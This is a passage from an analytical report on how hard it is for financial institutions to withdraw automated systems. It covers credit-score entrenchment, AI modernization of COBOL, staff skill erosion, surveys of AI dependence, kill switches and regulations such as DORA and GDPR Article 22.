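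The lenders' agreements also had to change, because the guides that set the terms on which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy loans required Classic FICO. In April 2026 both changed their terms to allow VantageScore 4.0, but at first only for 21 approved lenders. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, joined them. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) says the change brings in the first new mortgage score models in decades and should lower costs after years of rising prices. Fair Isaac had been able to raise its prices while lenders had no other score to use.

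On September 30, 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began charging the same fees whichever of the two scores a lender used, according to *VantageScore 4.0 Updates & Implementation* (2026) by Certified Credit, which sells credit reports. This makes VantageScore easier to adopt, but it may also tempt lenders to submit whichever score is higher if they can choose for each loan. In August, Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* page still listed FICO 10T as due "at a later date", and lenders outside the rollout had to keep using Classic FICO.

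Eight years after the law, the old score is still in use, alongside a second one. A lender that keeps its own mortgages could have changed scores in 2018, or stopped using scores and had underwriters read the files, but a lender that sells its mortgages to Fannie Mae could do neither. The model was easy to replace, but the fees, records and agreements that had developed around it were not. This largely fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment.

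### Can AI translate the old code?

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its programming tool, Claude Code, could do much of the work of modernizing COBOL systems. It said the tool could trace which programs depend on one another and document how they work, which had once taken consultants years, and that fewer and fewer developers understood COBOL. IBM, which sells the mainframe computers that run much of this code, lost 13% of its market value in a day, according to Slashdot's *IBM Shares Crater 13% After Anthropic Says Claude Code Can Tackle COBOL* (2026).

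The fall in IBM's shares reflects what investors expected, not what the tool had done for a bank. Anthropic had a product to sell, and its claim still left people to supervise the work, as heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems* notes. IBM had an interest too. *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), a post by an IBM executive, argues that translating code and modernizing a platform are different jobs, yet IBM sells a tool that translates COBOL into Java, a more widely used language. IBM also claims that another AI project has made its own developers 45% more productive, but faster programming is not a finished migration, so the figure doesn't show how much a bank would save.

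A useful study would follow a bank's whole project and report what share of accounts matched between the old and new systems, how many hours people spent checking the AI's work, and what went wrong after the switch.

Even a very good AI code translator would reduce only part of the cost of replacing a system. Suppose a replacement costs $1 billion, of which $300 million goes on working out what the old code does and rewriting it. If AI cuts that part by two-thirds, the project still costs $800 million. TSB would have gained little, since its trouble came from the way two new data centers worked together. ASX might have gained more, because a tool that read all of CHESS might have spotted the miscount before 2024, provided it didn't raise so many harmless warnings that people missed the important one.

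AI could help banks withdraw their software more than the argument over COBOL suggests. If AI could accurately list the software's rules in plain English, the list would be as useful to clerks taking over the work as to programmers. A bank would still need years to hire and train enough clerks for millions of accounts.

The bank may also replace old code its staff don't understand with new code they don't understand. If AI turns ten million lines of COBOL into Java in a few months, nobody at the bank will have read most of the Java. Its programmers may then need AI for the next change, and will be tempted to accept the output uncritically, as Rosenberg feared. Still, they could run both versions on the same transactions and compare the balances, which doesn't require anyone to understand every line. They could also use a different company's AI next time. I think AI will probably make it cheaper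 to replace a particular program, but will do little to reduce how much a bank relies on software and may add another supplier it can't easily do without.

### Do these systems only grow?

Banks have replaced old code, so Weizenbaum's expectation that each generation would pass on larger systems to the next is wrong as a rule about code. Commonwealth Bank replaced programs that had been growing for more than 45 years, and later replaced the new ones too. TSB left Lloyds' platform permanently, though it handled the move badly.

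He was more accurate about CHESS and the mortgage score, where institutions found it easier to add than to remove. The miscount in CHESS dates from 2014, when ASX introduced a product called mFund, and that change contributed to the failure ten years later. He was also right about how much work software does, because none of these institutions gave any of it back to people when they replaced their systems. Commonwealth Bank's new core added instant account opening, another service that clerks would struggle to provide.

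ASX also owns Austraclear, which settles more than A$80 billion of bond and other debt transactions a day. Austraclear replaced its 20-year-old software in 2006, and after some early outages the new system became very reliable. But that system is now 20 years old itself, and Whitfield and colleagues report that only a small group of developers maintains its code.

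## Whether staff can still do the work after automation

ASX depended on a few long-serving people who knew how its software worked. A firm that withdraws its software needs people who know how to do the work the software did. They may be hard to find, because employees stop practising a job once software does it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that engineers who automate a plant usually leave its operators to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls fail.

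Operators who only monitor an automated plant get little practice, so their physical skills deteriorate and knowledge they seldom use becomes harder to recall. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. They also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this.

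Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would never acquire.

An underwriter has more time than the operator of an overheating reactor, because a loan application can wait an hour while the underwriter consults a manual or a colleague. Skill loss may therefore do less damage in lending than in a cockpit. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work for failures that develop within seconds, which is slow compared with high-frequency trading. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

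Her paper is a short argument based on earlier studies of operators, and it doesn't measure how quickly people lose a skill.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of office workers who lost a system they had relied on for years. They worked for a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 staff that does accounting for other companies. Part of this work is tracking fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation.

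A company's accounts and tax return can treat the same asset differently. Suppose the company buys a machine for €100,000 and in the first year deducts €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 on its tax return. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. With hundreds of assets, small mistakes can add up to a mismatch that is hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm began using specialized software that calculated both figures and produced completed tax forms. In 2015 its managers moved all accounting to a single system. That system had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. Most of the firm's accounting stayed automated, but the change came close to a withdrawal of automation for this one task.

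The accountants had forgotten how to handle the difficult cases. They also didn't know about some steps the old software had carried out, so nobody recorded the depreciation differences. Months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why the balance sheets didn't match, and the firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the case, reports that the accountants had been unable to list everything they needed from the new system. The firm had left out the function that recorded the differences because somebody mistook it for a luxury.

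Neither the accountants nor their managers had noticed the loss of skill, because the old software hardly ever made mistakes. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use," the team leader recalled. (FAMSyst is the researchers' pseudonym for the software.) Questions from the tax agency, once a routine part of the job, almost stopped. When one did arrive, the software had often prepared an answer, which one accountant said she just copied and pasted. The software could also show how it reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. The firm relied on one employee, whom it sent to outside courses, to keep the others up to date. It didn't test what the others knew, and that employee left soon after the firm dropped the software.

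To recover the skill, the accountants opened old client records in an offline version of the software and copied its forms into Excel to work out its logic. They studied tax law and wrote their own manuals. The firm held workshops and required outside training. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The work still took longer than before, and one accountant who used to handle fixed assets on the side now spent most of her time on them. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive parts again.

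The team relearned a complicated task in two years while still serving clients, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reverse automation. But it could draw on the supplier's consultants, the old software and colleagues who understood tax law. If every accounting firm had dropped the software in the same year, the consultants could not have helped them all.

The evidence consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves. They were describing past events, and nobody had measured their skills before or after. The firm used the software for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the 2023 paper.

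### How skill loss feeds itself

The 2023 paper describes two ways to make a burdensome task easier. People can do it attentively until they become good at it, which takes time, or they can hand it to software, which helps immediately. Those who rely on software tend to become complacent and pay less attention, so their skills fade. The task would then be harder to do by hand, so they rely on the software even more.

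Suppose an accountant takes 10 hours to prepare a set of accounts by hand and 1 hour with software, so the software saves 9 hours. A few years later, the same accountant might need 15 hours by hand, and the software would then save 14. It would look more valuable even though it hadn't improved, and the firm would find it harder to give up.

Managers can start a similar process. Because the software improves the firm's results, they see no reason to enforce training, and the staff pay even less attention. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built this model from a single firm and then asked other professional accountants whether it made sense to them. The accountants found it useful, but that doesn't show how common the pattern is. The study also can't show when the accountants stopped understanding the task, the threshold that Weizenbaum left undefined.

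### What people add to a lending model

Lending experiments have larger samples and measure financial results, but most test how well people work with a model, not how they would manage without it.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that lent to business customers by letting them pay later. All of them used a scoring company's model that recommended how much credit to give each customer, and the sample covered nearly 500,000 borrowers. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommendation. Those lenders then increased their departures from the model's advice by 18% more than the others did.

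Lenders with the slider then did better on both customers' payments and their credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. When competing hard for a customer, lenders with the slider took on worse risks but won more sales. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

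The result suggests that lenders still know useful things about customers the model has little data on. It doesn't show that they could assess those customers without the model, because the slider started at the model's recommendation. A lender who raises a suggested limit from $50,000 to $60,000 may not know what limit to set without a suggestion.

*Rise of the Machines* compares people and software more directly, in a randomized experiment at a large American car lender. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people and defaulted 6.8% less often, with about 93 defaults for every 100 in a similar group underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

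On these figures, a lender that went back to human underwriters would earn about 9% less on its loans, which many lenders could survive. But the underwriters in the experiment belonged to a working department, and people who hadn't judged an application for ten years might do worse.

A company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses has brought loan officers back into decisions that AI had been making alone. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation about the company, says that officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided with the AI's advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the officers added more profit when a decision involved more soft information, meaning information that is hard to standardize, such as a borrower's business prospects. The case shows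 that a lender can restore human judgement after more than two years without it, but the company kept the AI, so it did not withdraw the system.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The experiment tested decisions made with AI, so it doesn't show how well officers would decide without it. A study of withdrawal would have to take the model away from officers who had used it for years and compare their decisions with those they made before they had it.

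### Doctors before and after AI

Medicine has a study closer to that design. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare the doctors' colonoscopies without AI from about three months before it arrived with those from about three months after.

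| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

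The clinics chose AI and non-AI days at random, but couldn't randomize whether patients came before or after AI was introduced. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but any other change at the clinics that winter could have contributed, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not fall, and the drop in adenomas per examination could be due to chance.

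Scimex notes that the results may not apply to less experienced doctors. It also quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study and called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they had expected a small effect at most. They said that a drop among most of the doctors suggested a real change in behavior.

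The doctors may have become used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen and searched less carefully on days without it. They had decades of experience, so it seems unlikely that within a few months they forgot what an adenoma looks like. If they were only searching less carefully, they might recover quickly once the AI was gone for good, but the study did not test this.

A clinic could easily miss such a decline. An earlier analysis of 20 randomized trials, which the study cites, found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points while it was on. If that gain and the 6-point loss both applied at one clinic, it would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI for more than about 43% of examinations, even though its doctors had become worse at working alone. Similarly, the accounting firm's managers saw good results and assumed that their staff still had the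 skills.

### When nobody learns the skill

The Polish doctors might regain their skill with practice, but a worker who never learned the skill needs full training. One of the accountants had not handled fixed assets before the software arrived, so in 2015 she had little earlier knowledge to draw on. She told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that people don't fully understand such work once software does it.

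Suppose a lender has 100 underwriters when it adopts a scoring model, loses 8% of them each year and hires no replacements. It would have about 43 left after ten years and about 19 after twenty. If each remaining underwriter can train two recruits a year, a lender that withdraws the model after ten years could rebuild a team of 100 within a year, while one that withdraws it after twenty would need about two years. A lender with no underwriters left would have to hire some from elsewhere to train recruits, and there might not be any if other lenders had also stopped replacing theirs.

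The loss of a whole generation is therefore much harder to reverse than one worker's rustiness, and it can happen without anyone forgetting anything.

Underwriters also learn slowly because they need to see how their decisions turn out. According to Bainbridge, this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so people don't retain classroom lessons without practice. A new mortgage underwriter may wait years to discover which borrowers default. A lender could speed up training by giving trainees old applications and then showing them what happened to the loans. But it knows the outcome only for applicants it approved, so trainees wouldn't learn whether those it refused would have repaid.

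### Do drills and rotation work?

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses to particular faults. She offered these proposals for discussion and did not test them.

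The Polish clinics unintentionally tested rotation, and the result was discouraging. After the AI arrived, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies the study counted, or 47%, without it. That is far more unaided work than any bank would plan for, yet their detection rate without AI still fell. It might have fallen further without this practice, but the study couldn't check because it had no group that always used AI. Still, regular practice may not be enough if people do it less attentively.

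There is also little evidence that drills help. Bank of England staff made the CLS payments by hand in 2014 using a procedure they had practised, but that was one narrow task on one morning. The accounting firm's skills improved after it introduced compulsory courses, workshops and manuals all at once. The accountants were also doing the work every day, so nobody can tell which of these helped. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave how to prevent skill loss to future research, but their case suggests that optional training and explanations built into software achieve little when staff have no reason to use them.

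A drill's design probably matters as much as how often a firm holds it. If the accountants had practised only the steps they knew about, they would still have missed the depreciation differences. In a better drill, they would have prepared a finished tax return from a client's raw records and compared it with the software's version. They would then have discovered the missing step while they still had the software to check the right answer.

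A firm that keeps only a few people in practice also won't have enough staff to replace its software. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and an underwriter can judge 10 a day, or 200 a month. Without its model, the lender would need 50 underwriters. If each needs four days of practice a month to stay competent, the lender has to send them 2,000 applications a month, or 20% of the total. Sending them 2% would keep only five underwriters in practice, 45 fewer than the lender would need if it switched the model off.

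## How dependent firms say they are, and what rules require them to be able to stop

Outsiders can seldom find out how many practised underwriters a bank keeps or how long it could last without its software. They mostly have to rely on what firms say in surveys and on laws that require firms to prepare for particular kinds of failure.

### What British firms report about AI

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed firms about AI four times. They published the latest results in October 2026 in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to Legal 500's legal briefing *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England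 And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The firms and the questions differed each time, so the rise may partly reflect who took part.

Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) describes the survey as voluntary and encourages firms to respond. The results could greatly overstate AI use if firms that use AI are more likely to reply. Suppose regulators write to 300 firms, half of which use AI. If 80% of the users reply but only 20% of the others do, 120 users and 30 non-users respond. The survey would then show 80% of firms using AI when the true figure is 50%.

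Most of the detail comes from the full survey, which only 105 firms completed. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps. They used them mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out themselves. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Even including planned projects, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times article, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own.

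This caution is hard to reconcile with the rest of finance unless "AI" means something fairly narrow. Banks' software already approves card payments without human review, and trading algorithms place orders faster than a person could read them. A bank could truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents while its older software makes millions of decisions a day, or that it uses no AI while being unable to operate without its core banking system. The survey therefore measures how much firms rely on one recent kind of software. This is probably the kind they could most easily withdraw, because many of them did the same work without it a few years ago.

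The 2024 survey measured automated decisions more directly. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 118 firms took part, and that about 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The 2% in 2026 is a share of firms, not uses, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy has stayed the same.

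A share of uses is also a poor measure of the share of decisions. A fraud model that scores ten million payments a day and a model that helps a marketing department word a letter each count as one use.

### Who supplies the systems

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, and 53% of those that firms considered most important. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the suppliers' share at a third of all uses.

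A few firms have a large influence on these figures. Lewis Silkin reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of the most important ones. If those ten firms bought 60% of their most important systems from suppliers and every other firm bought 40%, the combined figure would be about 52%, close to the survey's figure, even though the typical firm bought only 40%.

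Firms also often depend on the same companies. The three largest providers of cloud computing, which rent out computers in their own data centers, accounted for 79% of the cloud relationships that firms reported. The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships in that market. These figures count every relationship equally, so a bank that runs a chatbot on a rented computer adds as much to the total as a bank that keeps its accounts there.

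Firms said many of their relationships with cloud providers were both highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. An untested plan may rest on guesses. For example, a bank might assume it can copy its data to another provider in a weekend, then find that it takes three weeks.

Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about the ones they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built, compared with 24% for AI from suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. Weizenbaum worried about programs whose authors had left. These banks never employed the authors and usually can't read the code, so their own staff would struggle to reproduce the results.

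The supplier may also change the system while the bank is using it. The AI Consortium, a group of practitioners that the Bank of England and the FCA bring together, discussed this in February 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that firms may have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice. So a supplier can replace a bank's system without the bank choosing it. If the bank's underwriters spent last month checking their judgement against a model, and the supplier has since changed the model, they have to start again.

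The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), an international body that monitors the financial system for the G20 group of large economies, published advice on monitoring AI in October 2025, with a case study of how financial firms rely on a few suppliers. It considered how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could switch to a substitute. A fraud model is critical if a bank would have to stop payments without it, and the market is concentrated if most banks buy their fraud models from the same two companies. A bank's holiday-planning chatbot might come from an equally concentrated market without being critical.

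The Financial Stability Board wrote that dependence on suppliers is among the hardest weaknesses for regulators to monitor, because data are scarce, suppliers disclose little and the technology keeps changing. It also warned that generative AI "could lead to critical third-party dependencies", as quoted in Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up*.

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and head of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers about advanced AI, especially the cyberattacks it might make possible. According to the FSB's summary (2026), the letter asked financial institutions to make sure that they could respond to failures and recover from them, and that their critical suppliers were resilient. In practice, recovering usually means getting the software running again, so a bank could do everything the letter asked and still have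 nobody who could work without that software.

### What firms can't report

A bank knows who its own suppliers are but may not know who supplies them. Suppose it buys fraud detection from two companies so that one can take over if the other fails. If both companies run on the same cloud provider, a failure there stops both, but a bank that doesn't know about the shared provider would report the two companies as independent.

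Firms may not know about all their systems. In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 92% said their bank had at least one large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that was developed or running outside its formal controls. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes the survey, which the research firm FT Longitude ran with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. Both software companies sell AI to banks, and SAS also sells tools for managing AI risks, so they benefit if banks feel eager to use AI but unprepared to manage it.

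The same survey found that 42% of banks had no defined kill switch for an AI model that exceeded preset limits. All but one of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected AI to make such decisions by itself on a large scale by 2031. If these answers are right, many banks plan to automate more decisions before they have decided how to stop the systems that make them.

A kill switch lets a bank stop its credit model, but credit applications will keep arriving. Knowing that a bank has a switch doesn't tell us whether enough underwriters are ready to review the applications, whether another model will take over, or whether applicants will have to wait.

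Firms can also be sincerely wrong about how dependent they are. The managers of the accounting firm that gave up its software would presumably have said in a 2014 survey that their staff understood fixed assets, since they had no reason to doubt it until the software was gone. It would be more useful to ask a bank when its staff last processed a full day's work without the system, and how much of it they finished.

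Regulators may soon get evidence that depends less on firms' self-assessments. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near misses under the rules that already cover other major incidents. If the FCA asks for these details, reports on a stopped model would show who took over its work and how large the backlog became.

### Why governments can drop a system more easily

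Governments have withdrawn several automated systems that made decisions about welfare. From 2015 Australia used one, called Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and assumed they had earned it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work. The government then asked that person to repay benefits they had been entitled to. After legal challenges, it dropped this method and agreed to refund hundreds of millions of dollars. The Dutch government stopped using SyRI, a system that combined government records to look for likely welfare fraud, after a court ruled against the system in 2020.

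Both governments could withdraw these systems because the work could wait, shrink or stop. When Australia stopped averaging incomes, it still paid benefits each fortnight, using other software. The government lost a way of claiming money back, but staff could still investigate suspicious cases one at a time, as they had before. The same probably applies to software that predicts where crimes will happen, since police can still patrol without a forecast.

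If a court ordered a country's banks to switch off their payment system tomorrow, shops and employers would be affected within hours. Unlike the people harmed by Robodebt, who wanted it gone, most customers of a payment system want it to continue, even those with complaints about it. Among financial systems, a scoring model most resembles the welfare cases, because a lender can manage without it by refusing fewer people, deciding more slowly or lending less. But a lender that stops lending loses its income, whereas a welfare agency can keep operating without chasing doubtful debts.

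### Stopping a trading program within seconds

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its staff couldn't work out what to switch off. They had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on.

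The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones, and should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. But a later code change had left it unable to count those shares, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there as well.

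If Knight's losses were spread evenly, it was losing about $10 million a minute. Stopping all eight servers after two minutes would have saved most of the money, even if nobody understood the fault. Weizenbaum's warning about code that nobody remembers fits this case well, but the best response was to turn everything off.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, was already meant to prevent this kind of accident. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach an exchange if the orders would exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. For example, a broker might cap a program's holdings at $20 million of shares and reject any order that would exceed the cap. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for not having adequate controls. The rule is a restriction in the sense used here. Software has to enforce it because no employee can inspect thousands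 of orders a second.

The European Union's rules go further. Since 2018, firms that use algorithmic trading have needed a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their waiting orders on any exchange. They must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. Suppose a firm has just bought 100,000 shares at $50 and its program was about to sell them. The kill function cancels the order to sell, and the firm is left with $5 million of shares. If the price falls 2% before a trader sells them, the firm loses $100,000. It therefore needs a few people who can see what it owns and sell it, but neither the American nor the European rule requires them to carry on trading in the program's place.

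One firm can stop in this way because others keep trading. When many fast traders stopped at once in the flash crash of 2010, some shares sold for a cent, and a working kill switch at each firm would not have helped.

Members of the AI Consortium have similarly suggested that for some new uses of AI with especially serious consequences, firms might need predefined circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a limit. Setting the limit in advance helps because people in a crisis, like Knight's staff, may be slow to agree that they are in one.

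### Keeping a service going

A bank can't solve a payments failure by stopping payments, so British regulators require firms to limit disruption instead. Banks, insurers and other important firms must identify the services whose failure would seriously harm customers or the financial system, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption that would be tolerable. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible circumstances, and they must test whether they can.

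Suppose a bank decides that its customers could go without making payments for at most 24 hours. It could meet that standard with a second data center, a contract with another company, or a team of clerks who send the most urgent payments by hand. The rule doesn't favor any of these. A bank will usually choose the one that handles the most payments for the least money, which is likely to be another computer system.

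The time limit also makes the clerks' task easier than it would be after a withdrawal. If they can send 5% of a day's payments by hand, they may be able to handle those for hospitals and house buyers until the computers return in the evening. After a week without computers, at the same rate, nearly five days' payments would be waiting. A bank could pass every test of its impact tolerance and learn almost nothing about how it would manage that week.

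The FCA has recently applied similar thinking to AI. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator expects firms to test their AI systems under stress, maintain fallback options, and understand how far they rely on a few suppliers or a single model. This guidance relies on existing rules, which the FCA expects firms to apply to AI in proportion to their circumstances, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

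"Fallback options" is a broad term. A lender could keep a second model ready, return to a simple scorecard that adds up a few points for income and past debts, or send applications to underwriters. The scorecard is still automated, but a clerk could work through it by hand, so a lender could switch off its computer and give similar answers more slowly.

### Leaving a supplier

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, exchanges and many other financial firms to have an exit plan for any outside technology supplier they use for a critical or important function. They must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must show how the firm would take back its data and services and either move them to another supplier or run them itself, without interrupting its business. The contract with the supplier must give the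 firm enough time to do this.

Such tests would have helped TSB, which discovered the faults in its new platform after it had left the old one. They also make a later exit easier. If a bank rehearses moving its data every two years, it will find out, for example, that a supplier stores dates in an unusual format while it still has time to write a converter.

But the law requires firms to have a way to move to another system, which this report calls replacement. "Run them itself" means the bank would operate the software on its own computers, and nothing in DORA requires it to keep clerks who could post transactions.

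It also looks mainly at one firm leaving at a time. Suppose three cloud providers each serve a third of Europe's banks, and one of them closes. Every bank it served may have a good plan for moving to one of the other two. But to take them all, the other two would each have to grow by half within weeks, and the banks would compete for the same engineers. A regulator could discover this problem only by adding the firms' plans together. The AI Consortium raised a related concern, that a shortage of computing capacity and expertise could limit how firms respond when a widely used AI service fails.

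Britain has a separate Critical Third Parties Regime for suppliers that are too important to lose, which lets regulators supervise them directly once the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, has designated them. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that a committee of MPs had criticized the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. Direct supervision might make those companies less likely to fail, but it could also make banks more comfortable depending on them. A bank that trusts its supplier's regulator has less reason to pay for a way to stop using that supplier.

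### Asking for a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A lender may still decide automatically if it needs to do so for a contract, if a law allows it or if the applicant explicitly agrees. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person step in.

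In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. Credit bureaus had been able to argue for years that they only calculated a number and that the lender decided what to do with it, but the court rejected this argument. Under the ruling, two companies can't avoid the law by dividing one automated decision between them.

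Of these rules, only this one requires a lender to have people who can judge a credit application, but it doesn't require many. The lender from the previous section receives 10,000 applications a month and would need 50 underwriters to do without its model. If it refused 2,000 applications and 5% of those applicants asked for a review, one underwriter could handle the 100 reviews in about ten days each month. If half of the refused applicants asked, the lender would need five underwriters.

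Those reviewers would also see only applications that the model had refused and the applicant had disputed, so they would get no practice at spotting a bad loan that looks good. Unless the lender hides the model's answer, they would know it before they start and may do little more than agree with it.

The EU's AI Act treats software that scores individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Lenders will have to assign trained people to oversee it, and its makers will have to design it so that those people can override or stop it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. They should help when a model goes wrong, but the law sets no minimum number of loans that a lender must be able to assess by hand after stopping it.

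### Paying when the network is down

People in Sweden and Norway pay for nearly everything electronically, and both countries have decided to protect cash. Swedish law requires the largest banks to provide places where people can withdraw cash and businesses can deposit it. In October 2024, Norway strengthened customers' right to pay with cash in shops.

Unlike the other fallbacks, cash lets two people complete a payment without any software. The buyer hands the seller a note, and nobody has to approve, clear or settle the payment.

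Cash works only for people who already have it when the network fails, since cash machines need the bank's computers too. A household that spends $70 a day on food and medicine and keeps $200 at home can manage for almost three days. Cash is also of little use for paying a mortgage or buying something from another city. A country that relied on cash for months would need many more notes, and people to count and transport them.

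Sweden's central bank has also been working with banks and shops to make it easier to buy essentials by card when the network is down. In an offline card payment, the shop's terminal accepts the card without contacting the bank, stores the payment and sends it later. If the terminal accepts payments of up to $50, and 1% of customers turn out not to have the money, the average loss is at most 50 cents per payment, which is a reasonable price for a few days of trade. But the stored payments accumulate, and the shops get their money only when the banks' computers are running again.

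A right to pay in cash keeps the manual method in use on ordinary days, which an emergency plan can't do. Even a shop that takes only a few notes a week still has to keep change in the till and staff who know how to give it.
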